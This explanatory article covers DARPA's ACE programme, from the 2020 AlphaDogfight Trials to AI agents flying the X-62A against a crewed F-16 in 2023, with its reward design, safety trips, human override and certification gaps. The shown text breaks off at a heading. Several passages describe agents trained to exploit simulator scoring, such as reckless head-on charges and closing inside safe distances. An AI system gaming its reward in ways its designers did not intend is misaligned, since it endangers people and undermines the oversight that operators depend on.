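# The September 2023 dogfights between the AI-flown X-62A and a crewed F-16

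## What was tested, and why was a dogfight chosen?

In September 2023, machine-learning software flew a fighter jet in mock close-range combat against a human pilot over Edwards Air Force Base in California. The software controlled the X-62A, also known as VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies for research. The human pilot flew an ordinary F-16. Both sides simulated their shots, and a safety pilot sat in the X-62A, ready to take over. The fights took place over two weeks, according to Defense News, and were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for high-risk research. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes them as the first in-air tests of AI flying an F-16 against a human-piloted F-16 within visual range. Officials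 have withheld the win-loss record. The work has since moved on to modified standard F-16s, and an AI agent was flying one in tests by July 2026, according to DARPA (2026).

### How a dogfight works, and why practice is dangerous

A dogfight is air combat within visual range, in which each pilot manoeuvres for a firing position and tries to deny one to the other. A fighter's gun points straight ahead, so the pilot aims it by aiming the whole aircraft. The best place to do that is behind the opponent, whose gun then points away. Pilots call this position the control zone, and a pursuer inside it keeps the advantage whatever the opponent does. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the zone as a rough cone spreading from the opponent's tail, 20 degrees wide at 2,000 feet and 40 degrees wide at 4,000.

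What a pilot must do depends on how the fight begins. A pilot who starts offensive is behind the opponent and has to get into position to shoot. A pilot who starts defensive has the opponent behind and must first survive, usually by turning so hard that the pursuer cannot aim or flies past. A neutral start favours neither side. In a high-aspect, or nose-to-nose, engagement, the aircraft fly roughly towards each other and pass at what pilots call the merge. Each pilot then has to guess what the other will do. In Sandboxx News' *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*, Major Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor who used to fly F-16s, called this the hardest part. Pilots watch for tiny changes in the direction of the other jet's lift, which reveal its next move.

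Pilots die in dogfight training even though no weapons are fired. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* (2024) shows a chart from DARPA's video about ACE of the mishaps and deaths in F-16 and F/A-18 dogfight training between 2000 and 2016. Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, spoke of dozens of midair collisions among those two types over the last few decades, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Across all F-16 flying, not just dogfight training, midair collisions account for about 24 percent of losses, on average one jet a year, and collisions with the ground account for half of losses and 75 percent of pilot deaths, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL).

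In October 2014, a student with 106 hours in the F-16 was flying alongside an instructor over Kansas in mock fights against a third F-16. During the second fight, the student lost sight of the instructor, and their jets collided sixteen seconds later, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported from the accident investigation. Hard turns are dangerous even without a collision. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16C Crash Cause Identified* describes a trainee from Luke Air Force Base in Arizona who blacked out under the G forces of a planned high-speed turn and died in the crash.

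### Written rules and learned behaviour

Fighters already carried software that could take control from a pilot. AFRL's *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology (ACAT)* describes Auto GCAS, a system on some F-16s that pulls the jet up when it is about to hit the ground. The Air Force had also tested a system to prevent midair collisions. The U.S. Air Force's *Pilots test collision-avoidance system* reports that a research aircraft and a standard F-16 flew at each other repeatedly, and the system separated them every time without help from the pilots.

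Systems of this kind are rule-based, meaning that engineers decide in advance what the aircraft should do under each condition. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built simulated dogfight opponents this way. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of such a rule: if an enemy is closing from behind, slow down sharply so that it overshoots. But a human opponent can always do something that the rules do not cover. The method is also slow. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) describes how developers interview experts, turn the answers into a model and the model into a script, and can lose knowledge at each step.

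With machine learning, the software works out its own behaviour from data or experience. The dogfighting agents (an agent is one trained piece of software that chooses the aircraft's manoeuvres) relied largely on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of the situation, *s*, and picks an action, *a*. The simulator then returns the new situation and a reward, *R*, which may be negative. Over very many runs the training adjusts the agent's policy, π, its mapping from situations to actions, so as to maximise the expected sum of rewards:

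$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t)\ \middle|\ \pi\right]$$

Designers don't tell the agent how to turn or when to shoot, but they do choose the rewards it learns from. Rewarding only hits on the enemy works badly in a dogfight, because a beginner may never hit anything and so never learn. Pope and colleagues, who built Lockheed Martin's agent, therefore added smaller rewards and penalties for such things as pointing closer to the opponent or flying too low. DeMay and colleagues warn that such additions often encourage behaviour that the designer did not intend. The added rewards and penalties also shape tactics. Two of the three sub-policies in Lockheed's agent were rewarded for pointing at the opponent from any side, and they learned to attack head-on.

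Engineers cannot read and check the rules behind learned behaviour. Valpiani said in DARPA's video that parts of machine learning are "not fully understandable", and that neither civil nor military aviation had a way to certify it for flight-critical systems.

### What ACE was for

ACE began in 2019. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) gives its aim as trusted, scalable, human-level autonomy for air combat, with "human-machine collaborative dogfighting as its challenge problem". According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme in its early years, imagined a pilot who leaves the turning and shooting to software and becomes a "battle manager" supervising several aircraft. This arrangement works only if the pilot trusts the software. General Mark Kelly,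 a former head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, had insisted that fighter pilots be satisfied that uncrewed wingmen were safe before the service bought thousands of them.

Javorsek explained in The War Zone's *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (2020) that dogfighting is a gateway to harder missions, such as suppressing enemy air defences, although he thought this kind of combat "probably less likely in the future". Pope and colleagues say ACE chose it because human pilots also learn dogfighting before those missions. Valpiani's reason was that dogfighting is dangerous, so software that pilots can trust in a dogfight has passed a severe test. DeMay and colleagues also point out that a one-against-one fight has fixed rules that translate easily into rewards, and that a computer can run it much faster than real time.

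After the flights, officials played down the dogfighting. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said that "dogfighting was the problem to solve" so that testing of AI in the air could begin (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who ran ACE by then, told reporters that the programme was "not primarily about dogfighting". Trust was indeed among the stated aims from the start, but DARPA also wrote in 2020 that ACE sought to automate air-to-air combat, so dogfighting was part of the goal as well as a convenient test.

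Trust is hard to measure. In PBS's *AI in Military Aviation*, a member of the Test Pilot School breaks it into whether the software can do the task at all, whether it does it well, and whether it does it safely and ethically. ACE also tried to measure how far pilots trust an agent to fight within visual range while they attend to the wider battle. Air Force test pilots flew two-seat L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their physical responses. In late January 2023 the Test Pilot School held another trust event in simulators, and it planned follow-up flights in the X-62A for later that year. DARPA described the sensor readings as clues, which seems right, since a relaxed pilot may trust the agent or may simply have stopped watching it. DARPA's announcement included no results.

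### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Before testing AI in a real aircraft, DARPA wanted to know whether software could learn to dogfight. It paid for a competition in simulated F-16s, the AlphaDogfight Trials, and chose eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. APL built the simulator and the practice opponents. The teams started in September 2019 and met for preliminary trials that autumn and in January 2020. By January, the leading agents were flying something like basic fighter manoeuvres. Because of the pandemic, DARPA added a virtual scrimmage in May and moved the final from Las Vegas to a live stream on 18 to 20 August 2020.

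On the first day of the final event, the teams' agents fought APL's, which ranged from a "zombie" that flew straight and level to an agent trained entirely by fighting copies of itself. On the second day, the teams fought one another. The top four advanced to a knockout on the third day. Each match had 20 engagements, with neither aircraft starting at an advantage. Heron beat Aurora by 17 kills to 2, Lockheed beat PhysicsAI 13 to 2, and Heron beat Lockheed 16 to 4 in the final.

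Heron was a company of about 30 people. Ben Bell, one of its engineers, said its agent adjusted the controls about 10 times a second, while most rivals seemed to do so about 50 times (Aviation Today, 2020). The lower rate made the agent's flying smoother and forced it to commit to a path that would keep the target in its sights. The agent specialised in accurate head-on shots.

The champion, Heron's agent, then fought a human F-16 pilot from the District of Columbia Air National Guard with the call sign "Banger", a graduate of the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and fought five guns-only engagements from neutral starts at various altitudes. The agent won all five, most of them quickly, by hitting Banger's aircraft as the two approached each other. In the fifth, Banger changed tactics, pulled away in hard turns and lasted longer, but lost again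 without having landed a shot.

DeMay and colleagues concluded that the top teams could beat expert human pilots, "albeit with some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information". According to Pope and colleagues, the simulator gave each agent its own position, speed, attitude, fuel and thrust, as well as the opponent's exact position, velocity, attitude and remaining health, all without sensor noise. An agent never had to find the enemy or work out which way it was turning, which Lee called the hardest part of a dogfight. APL designed Banger's display to offer matching information, but Banger had to read it through a headset while flying. Bell acknowledged that the set-up put the human at a disadvantage. It did spare Banger the physical strain of the fifth fight, which included turns at nine times the force of gravity.

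Lockheed's agent, which had lost badly to Heron's, also won 5-0 against a graduate of the instructor course, though the two agents had very different designs. Both may have been far better than the pilots, but they also had the same perfect information and fought under the same rules, which may help explain the matching scores.

Those rules rewarded flying that no instructor would allow. An agent did damage whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and within about one degree of straight ahead, a circle some 52 feet in radius at the far end. At a distance of *d* feet the damage per second was

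$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

so closer was better, all the way down to 500 feet. In the later live tests the agents had to respect a bubble of 1,000 feet around the other aircraft. The most valuable fifth of the simulator's damage scale lay inside that bubble. There was a floor at 1,000 feet of altitude, and an agent that broke it lost, but Pope and colleagues mention no penalty for a collision. Nor did the simulations include limits to keep the aircraft from breaking under its own manoeuvres, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine; the developers added those before the live flights. Defense News likewise reported that the agents had not yet learned to follow the training rules that protect pilots in practice combat.

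Heron's tactics suited the simulation well. Human pilots who watched the trials said its head-on charges would violate training regulations. Bell said that if the agent "sees a 51% chance of scoring a kill" on the way into a neutral merge, it takes it. That makes sense in a game where the penalty for losing is a point. Bell said Heron could make the agent more cautious, but that would change the agent that won 5-0, and nobody had measured how well the changed version would fight.

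It was also unclear whether a policy trained in one simulator would work anywhere else. Pope and colleagues found that when they ran the same network with the same inputs on a different type of graphics processor, its outputs differed by about one part in a million. Repeated 50 times a second, this difference sometimes turned a win into a loss. They fixed the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places. A real F-16 differs from its simulated version by much more than that, and the team planned to begin the move to real aircraft by building a better simulator with imperfect information and more than one kind of aircraft.

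## How did the software fly the X-62A, and did anyone have to stop it?

The agents that flew the X-62A learned to dogfight in simulation, as earlier agents had in 2020. They had to pass a series of tests before flying the real jet. In flight, their commands went through several other systems instead of directly to the control surfaces, and the last of these systems could disconnect the agent and return control to a human.

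### Training and entry tests

The companies EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Shield AI, along with APL, supplied agents for the first flights, in December 2022, according to the DARPA announcement that Space War reprinted. Shield AI had bought Heron Systems, which had won the AlphaDogfight Trials, in 2021, according to The Debrief's *DARPA’s Groundbreaking “ACE” Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight*.

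To train Shield AI's agents, current and former fighter pilots broke the mission into tasks and set objectives for those tasks, which became the basis of the rewards, according to an interview with the company in The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024). In Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, its engineer Chris Graham describes simulations that ran around the clock, with millions of dogfights a day against a league of opponents. The best agents met increasingly strong adversaries. Such a league usually includes earlier versions of the agent as well as rivals, because an agent that trains only against its latest self can become very good at beating that one opponent and lose the ability to handle a style it no longer meets.

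Hefron put the total at "billions" of simulations and said that the software had not learned from reports of human pilots' engagements, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But Shield AI told The Aviationist that it combines reinforcement learning with handwritten rules of thumb, and it declined to discuss the agents on the X-62A, so it is unclear how much of their flying was learned and how much engineers wrote. The developers also used different kinds of network. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits the ACE team with training a liquid time-constant network for live flight within six months. The units in such a network respond faster or slower depending on their input.

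Shield AI's engineers then tested a trained agent in detailed physics simulations, next connected it to real aircraft hardware on the ground, and finally let it fly under supervision. Johns Hopkins APL's *AI-Piloted Aviation* also lists small-scale aircraft among the lab's contributions to ACE.

To qualify for live flight, Shield AI's agents had to kill the opponent in more than 90 percent of the matches they started on the offensive and die in fewer than 10 percent of those they started on the defensive. The company gives no threshold for nose-to-nose starts. It also scored how smoothly an agent moved the controls, how efficiently it used G forces and how accurately it aimed the gun. These requirements are not results from the flights against the crewed F-16, and they are hard to interpret because Shield AI does not specify the opponents. A weak opponent would make the 90 percent threshold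 easy to meet.

An agent could pass and still be unpleasant to fly against. On early test flights, pilots complained that Shield AI's software closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, a complaint similar to the one pilots had made about Heron's head-on charges in 2020. The test pilots suggested a rule of thumb linking approach speed to distance from the target. Engineers built it into the training, and Graham reports that precision and safety improved at once.

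### From the agent to the control surfaces

The X-62A could take commands from unfamiliar software because the Air Force had built it to imitate other aircraft. In a flight described in Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI* (2023), the pilot first reached the right altitude and speed. The person in the front seat loaded a model of the aircraft to imitate, and the pilot switched the imitation on. The person in front then used a tablet to load an AI agent and pressed a button to let it fly.

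From then on, the agent's commands passed through a chain of systems from different builders. APL supplied the ACE Distributed Operations Manager (ADOM), a software framework that let agents from every developer work with the same jet. ADOM also contained the simulated weapons and the training rules, and it linked the aircraft to the ground so the pilots and the test team could follow the fight. "Without ADOM, the AI agents can't fly the X-62A," Mike Avera, APL's technical lead for ACE, told Johns Hopkins APL's press office. APL ran this framework for all the agents and also supplied some of them.

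The agents ran on the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS), a computer system designed by Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works to host software from many organisations. Public descriptions don't make clear exactly where ADOM ends and SACS begins. The VISTA Simulation System (VSS) came after SACS. Calspan, a flight-test company, designed and installed the VSS, and Lockheed contributed a model-following algorithm to it, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory.

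The VSS turned a command into movements of the real jet. Thurling and Landers (2001), in *VISTA*, presented an older version that did this by adding two terms:

$$u = K_c\,c + K_r\,y$$

Here *u* is the set of commands to the control surfaces, *c* is the input from the pilot or software, and *y* is the jet's response, measured by its sensors. Engineers choose the multipliers *K* so that the jet reacts as the imitated aircraft would. In model following, the computer calculates how the imitated aircraft would move, then drives the real surfaces to produce the same motion.

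The X-62A imitated an F-16 even when the test called for an F-16. Christopher Cotting, the Test Pilot School's director of research, told Breaking Defense that this removed the quirks that distinguish one F-16 from another. It should also have made the move from simulation to flight easier, since the real aircraft was imitating a computer model. Still, Hefron reported "some differences" from the simulations after the December 2022 flights, though no major problems, and Graham calls the mismatch one of the most significant lessons of the live tests.

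The VSS ran alongside the F-16's original flight control computer rather than replacing it, according to Calspan (2022). In the 2001 design, the VSS sent five surface commands and a throttle command. The pilot or automatic monitors could disconnect it, and the F-16's normal control laws then took over.

### What could stop it

The mildest protection was the set of training rules and safety protocols that APL wrote into the ADOM software. APL staff also watched for problems during preparations. APL does not say whether ADOM blocked a command that would have broken a rule or only alerted the people watching.

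Breaking some limits ended the fight. Pilots call "knock it off" to stop a practice engagement, and Shield AI says two of the criteria for that call in ACE were an aircraft dropping below 10,000 feet or coming within 1,000 feet of another. The altitude limit was ten times as high as the floor in the AlphaDogfight Trials, which left much more room to recover from a mistake.

The safety trips were a separate system from the late 1990s that monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. The engineers who upgraded the X-62A in 2022 did not change them. Before any agent flew, the Test Pilot School spent the autumn of 2022 checking that the F-16's controls still worked properly with the new VSS and SACS aboard.

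A trip fires as the aircraft approaches one of the limits, and the VSS disconnects. The agent can reach the control surfaces only through the VSS, so its commands stop having any effect. The F-16's own control laws steady the jet, and the safety pilot takes over. But the jet keeps the motion it had at the cut-off, such as a hard roll with its nose down. Bill Gray, who flew as a safety pilot in ACE, told The Air Current that "you have to almost take a breath for a second", explaining that things look bad at first and then slowly get better.

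Officials gave the closest approach as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the jets' closing speed, they covered most of that distance, about 1,760 feet, every second. They were due to pass each other at the merge, so a trip at that moment would not necessarily have been disastrous, but a jet that suddenly stopped turning could have surprised the other pilot. The trips kept the X-62A within its own flight envelope, which limits things like speed and load. Public descriptions do not mention a trip based on distance to another aircraft, so keeping the jets apart seems to have depended on the training rules and the pilots.

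The limits may also have affected the fighting. In 2001, the X-62A could pull no more than 6.8 g with the VSS engaged, according to Thurling and Landers, while an F-16 can pull 9. It is unclear whether that limit still applied in 2023. If it did, the agents could not turn as hard as their human opponent could.

The last protection was the safety pilot, who sat in the back seat with a full set of F-16 controls and could switch off the agent and the simulation at any time. The job required an experienced F-16 instructor with special training, and in January 2023 only three people were qualified, Breaking Defense reported. The front seat required no flying qualification, but on the ACE flights before the dogfights both people aboard were pilots, and they switched between agents to compare them.

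### Did anyone have to stop it?

No safety pilot had to use the switch during the dogfights, according to Kohler's official account. In its description of the flights leading up to the dogfights, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Hefron also told journalists the pilots never had to take control from the AI. Valpiani said in DARPA's video, which The Debrief quotes, that "there were no violations of the training rules" in the test campaign.

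There is no sign that any of this is false, but it leaves out the safety trips, which automatically disconnect the agent and give the jet to the safety pilot. If an agent had pulled too hard and set one off, the pilot would have taken over without touching the switch, and it would still be true that no pilot had to stop the software. A trip would not have to involve a broken training rule either, since a jet can come close to its load limit with the opponent a mile away.

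None of the public accounts gives the number of trips that fired in the dogfights or the flights before them. Gray's description of a trip doesn't settle whether there were any, because the Test Pilot School has been flying this jet for more than two decades and he may have been describing another flight. A few trips would not be damning, since the system exists so that experimental software can make mistakes safely. But the number would show how often the agents flew to the edge of what was allowed, and anyone who wanted to fly them in an aircraft without this protection would need to know it.

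The claim about training rules is stronger because it concerns how the aircraft behaved, not just what the pilots did. The reason for the clean record is less clear. Valpiani presented it as evidence of the potential of machine learning, but if ADOM blocked forbidden commands, the record was partly due to ordinary software that people wrote. The agents' training and the pilots' choice of starting positions would have helped too.

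Shield AI's statement that "near-zero safety violations" were a top priority is compatible with Valpiani's statement that there were "no violations", because Shield AI was describing a goal rather than an outcome. A target of near zero also makes sense for an agent that fights millions of simulated engagements a day, in which a few violations are almost inevitable.

The outcome comes from far fewer trials. Officials counted 21 test flights in the programme up to September 2023. Suppose that Valpiani's claim covers all of them and that every flight had the same chance, *p*, of a violation. The probability of a clean record is then

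$$(1-p)^{21}$$

which stays above 5 percent until *p* reaches about 13 percent. So a clean record over 21 flights cannot rule out a violation in every eight or so. The true rate may well have been much lower, and a flight could contain several engagements, each of them a chance to break a rule. On the other hand, the developers kept changing the software, so the flights did not test one finished agent 21 times.

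Officials discussed two kinds of risk in the flights. Gray told The Air Current that every test flight had been "low risk", even though "completely unproven robots" were flying the jet. He explained that in flight testing, "low risk" means that a test is no more dangerous than normal flying in an F-16. In DARPA's video, Valpiani said that the X-62A's safety features had allowed the team to take "elevated technical risk". Technical risk is the chance that the new technology fails to do its job. The team could accept a high chance that an agent would fly badly because the trips and the safety pilot made it unlikely that bad flying would hurt anyone. The Air Force Research Laboratory had made the same argument for the upgrade, saying that the trips allowed "larger and riskier steps" without affecting flight safety.

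Gray's comparison is less reassuring for the dogfights than for the earlier flights against simulated opponents. Normal F-16 flying includes dogfight practice, which sometimes kills pilots, and the trips offer little obvious protection against a second aircraft.

### Certifying software that learns

All these protections made it possible to fly the agents without first proving they were safe, which nobody knew how to do. Valpiani repeated to reporters in April 2024 that no route to certification existed, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*.

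To certify software, engineers normally write down what it must do, then show that each part of the code serves a requirement and passes its tests. A neural network does not divide into such parts, and no particular parameter corresponds to a rule such as staying above 10,000 feet. According to The Aviationist, the developers adjusted up to 8 million parameters per agent in a single four-week test period. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a review by the engineering standards body SAE International, examined why existing standards could not be relied on for AI in safety-critical systems, as a first step towards a new standard.

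That new standard is late. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write guidelines for machine learning in aircraft. In August 2025, slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

Regulators have also begun writing rules for AI, but these do not yet cover a system like the one on the X-62A. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them, and in September 2026 the agency had still not responded to the public comments, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). EASA extended its work to reinforcement learning and advanced automation in June 2026, but in a concept paper, not binding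 rules. EASA's rules are also civil, and the US Air Force judges the airworthiness of its own aircraft, so Valpiani's point still largely holds.

The Air Force has kept the learned software separate from the parts of the aircraft that must not fail. Kohler describes ACE as the first use of machine learning in "flight-critical systems", and the agents did steer the jet. Yet Thurling and Landers had classed the older VSS computers as "NOT safety of flight critical", because the F-16 could fly without them. An official on a parallel programme told the Air Force Research Laboratory that this separation let the team change an agent and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems. Shield AI likewise argues that engineers can certify the aircraft separately if the agent only manoeuvres it and uses its weapons.

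The newer AI-flown F-16s follow this approach. According to DARPA (2026), their modification kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and a pilot aboard can flip a switch to return to human control. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general managing the programme at DARPA, said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of AI in combat.

An uncrewed aircraft has no safety pilot to take over when a trip fires, so it would need either learned software that engineers can certify or other software that can reliably restrain the learned software. In a recent campaign called HAVE HOLIDAYS, the X-62A team tested such restraints, meant to keep an AI system within limits that its operators set, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*.

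## What was flown, in what order, and how often was the software changed?

ACE's agents flew the X-62A in tests in December 2022, April 2023 and September 2023, and faced a human pilot in a real aircraft only in September. This came sooner than the test team expected. Ten months earlier, on 30 November 2022, Cotting had told Breaking Defense that flights against human pilots in real fighters were "still quite a ways out". ACE had also planned to fly smaller aircraft before a full-size jet, but the X-62A let it skip that phase and save a year or more, according to DARPA.

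### December 2022 and April 2023

The first AI flight was due on 1 December and took place on 9 December. Less than two hours later, the X-62A took off again with a completely different AI. ACE shared the jet with Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO), an Air Force Research Laboratory programme whose agents practised basic flying and navigation and fought a simulated enemy beyond visual range.

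ACE's agents dogfought simulated opponents, so there was no risk of colliding with them, but the agents had to stay inside real airspace boundaries. Hefron said that each flight covered many test points, or planned trials of a particular situation, with different starting conditions and opponents.

The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December. Terry Wilson, who managed AACO, told Breaking Defense there were about eight flights for ACE and roughly six for AACO, or about 14 in total. Twelve fits the calendar better, because there were six working days from the first AI flight to 16 December and Cotting said the jet could fly twice a day. Wilson's numbers were approximate, and he may have counted a flight twice if it carried agents from both programmes.

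Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) says the AI flew the jet for more than 17 hours, which FlightGlobal treats as the December total. An average of about 85 minutes for each of the 12 flights seems high, since the pilot first had to take the jet to the right altitude and speed, so the total may include time when a human was flying.

The X-62A then went in for routine inspections. AI agents flew it again in April 2023, according to Defense News, but officials have said very little about those flights.

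### September 2023: a real opponent

For about two weeks in September, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The fights were first defensive, then offensive, then high-aspect, according to Lieutenant Colonel Maryann Karlen, then the Test Pilot School's deputy commandant, in a DARPA video quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*. This order gradually increased the agent's responsibility for avoiding a collision.

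When the X-62A is defending, the F-16 pilot is behind it, can see it, and controls much of the distance between the jets. If the agent turns or slows down suddenly, the F-16 pilot can break off.

In an offensive engagement, the agent decides how fast to close on a pilot who has to look back over a shoulder to see the X-62A and may lose sight of it. The agent also has to predict where the target is going and keep the X-62A's nose pointed there long enough to shoot.

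A high-aspect engagement is even more dangerous because the jets' speeds add up. Neither the pilot nor the agent can keep a safe distance just by slowing down, and the agent has to predict the human's next move at the merge.

Defense News reports that the X-62A started some fights at a disadvantage. These may simply have been the defensive engagements.

The jets also manoeuvred vertically, which adds the risk of running out of height. A jet that dives gains speed and needs more room to pull out. If it holds a constant speed *v* and pulls a steady *n* times the force of gravity, the height it loses while levelling out from a vertical dive is

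$$h = \frac{v^2}{g}\ln\frac{n}{n-1}$$

At 550 miles per hour and 5 g, this comes to about 4,500 feet. With a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, an agent diving straight down would have to start pulling out at about 14,500 feet while keeping track of an opponent above or below it.

### The closest pass

If the jets had been heading straight at each other at the closest pass, which officials put at 2,000 feet and 1,200 miles per hour (1,760 feet per second), they would have met in

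$$t = \frac{2000}{1760} \approx 1.1\ \text{seconds}$$

That leaves little time to correct a mistake. A jet that immediately accelerated sideways at 5 g would move about 104 feet before the jets met, roughly three times the wingspan of an F-16. If the pilot took half a second to react, it would move only 33 feet, or about one wingspan. A real jet would move even less, because it also needs time to roll and build up the turn. Safety at that distance therefore depends on both jets already being on paths that miss each other. The jets in September must have been on such paths, since they never came closer than 2,000 feet.

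The 1,200 miles per hour was almost certainly the speed at which the jets approached each other, although some news reports give it as the speed of each jet. The Washington Times (2024), for example, has the X-62A itself travelling that fast. A jet flying at 1,200 miles per hour could hardly dogfight. The radius of a level turn is

$$r = \frac{v^2}{g\sqrt{n^2-1}}$$

so doubling the speed makes the turn four times as wide. At 5 g, a jet flying at 600 miles per hour turns with a radius of about 0.9 miles. At 1,200, the radius is 3.7 miles, and a full circle would be more than seven miles across. Copp (2024), in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, reported a speed of just over 550 miles per hour for the X-62A in a similar fight the following May. Two jets flying head-on at that speed would close at more than 1,100.

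Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the X-62A was flying at Mach 2 (twice the speed of sound). Sound travels at about 760 miles per hour at sea level and 660 in the cold air above 36,000 feet, so Mach 2 is at least 1,320 miles per hour. The magazine probably converted the same 1,200 miles per hour loosely and mistakenly applied it to one jet.

### How many flights, and how many fights?

The Defense Department's programme update of 17 April 2024 reported 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The War Zone, describing DARPA's video, says these flights took place across all three periods, so the total includes the September dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine instead says 21 "non-dogfight" flights took place before the dogfights began.

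The magazine is probably wrong. Defense News and Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) relied on the same press call of 19 April 2024, and both count the 21 flights through September. The earlier flights were also not all "non-dogfight", since ACE's agents had been fighting simulated opponents at close range since December.

Other accounts mix up the dates. Strauss (2024), in Air & Space Quarterly, starts the 21 flights in September 2023 and ends them with a dogfight in mid-April 2024, which is when officials announced the tests. Aerospace America includes the fight against the crewed F-16 among the December 2022 flights. Copp reported that "about two dozen similar flights" followed the first dogfight in September 2023. This could be correct, because testing continued into 2024, but the number is close enough to 21 that these may be the same flights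 with the wrong dates.

It is less clear whether the 21 flights include AACO's. The War Zone describes the 21 as flights "in support of ACE", which suggests that AACO's are excluded. If so, six to eight of the 21 probably took place in December, leaving 13 to 15 for April and September. If the 21 include all 12 December flights, only nine remain for April and September. Assuming at least one flight in April, the September dogfights took at most about 14 flights, and possibly only a few.

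When DARPA and the Air Force announced the tests, neither gave a separate count of flights or engagements for September. Officials cited national security for withholding the win-loss record, but the number of fights would not reveal who won them. The Air Force was more open about a later X-62A test in April 2026, when an AI agent used live infrared data to intercept a T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). At that rate, 14 flights in September 2023 would have included about 47 engagements, and five flights about 17. These are only rough guesses because an intercept is a different task from a dogfight, but the September total was more likely in the tens than the hundreds.

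### Changing the software between flights

The team made "over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changes" across the 21 flights, according to Kohler. That averages almost 4,800 lines per flight. The official statement does not include the counting method. The total could cover added, deleted or edited lines, and a line changed five times might count five times.

It is also unclear which software the figure covers. The War Zone takes it to mean the agents' code, but Johns Hopkins APL coordinated updates to the agents, the test points, the control laws and the software aboard the jet for each ACE flight test. The X-62A's developers also used Simulink, which can generate code from engineers' diagrams of a system. A small change to a diagram can alter many lines of generated code.

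The number of lines is an especially poor measure of how much an agent changed. A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and retraining can change millions of them without changing a line of the program that runs the network. Engineers can also rewrite thousands of lines without changing how the agent flies. The 100,000 lines are good evidence that the team could keep changing the software during a flight-test campaign, but not that the software got better.

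The Washington Times reported, based on DARPA's video, that the team retrained agents daily and reprogrammed them overnight. Hatch (2023), in *Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA*, says that updated agents sometimes flew in as little as 14 hours. That would let the team land in the late afternoon, change an agent overnight and fly it the next morning. Switching to an already prepared agent took only minutes.

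Valpiani told reporters that the team could upload changes while the jet was "holding short", or waiting beside the runway to take off. He said the crew could also switch between versions of the same agent in the air, between sets of fights. Defense News took this to mean that the team sometimes uploaded new software in flight, but he may have meant that the crew selected a version already on board, which would be easier.

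Changing software versions in the air makes for a better comparison. Both versions fly the same jet against the same opponent in the same weather, so a difference in performance is more likely to come from the software. The comparison is still imperfect because the human pilot may get tired or learn from the first version how to fight the second. The team could reduce this problem by varying the order, but officials have not said whether it did.

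The rule that Shield AI added after pilots found its agent too aggressive in gun approaches shows what a useful revision looked like. The company has not published the formula. A simple version would make the maximum closing speed proportional to the distance left before the 1,000-foot separation limit:

$$v_{\max} = k\,(d - 1000)$$

If *k* is 0.1 per second, an agent 3,000 feet away may close at up to 200 feet per second. If it always closes at the maximum allowed speed, after ten seconds it is about 1,740 feet away and closing at only 74 feet per second. From the same starting distance, an agent closing at a constant 500 feet per second would reach the 1,000-foot limit in four seconds. The slower approach gives the agent more time to aim, which may be why Shield AI reported better precision as well as better safety, though the company gives no figures for either. The engineers put the rule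 into the training, so the agent had to learn to follow it, and training alone does not guarantee that it always would.

### What the simulator got wrong

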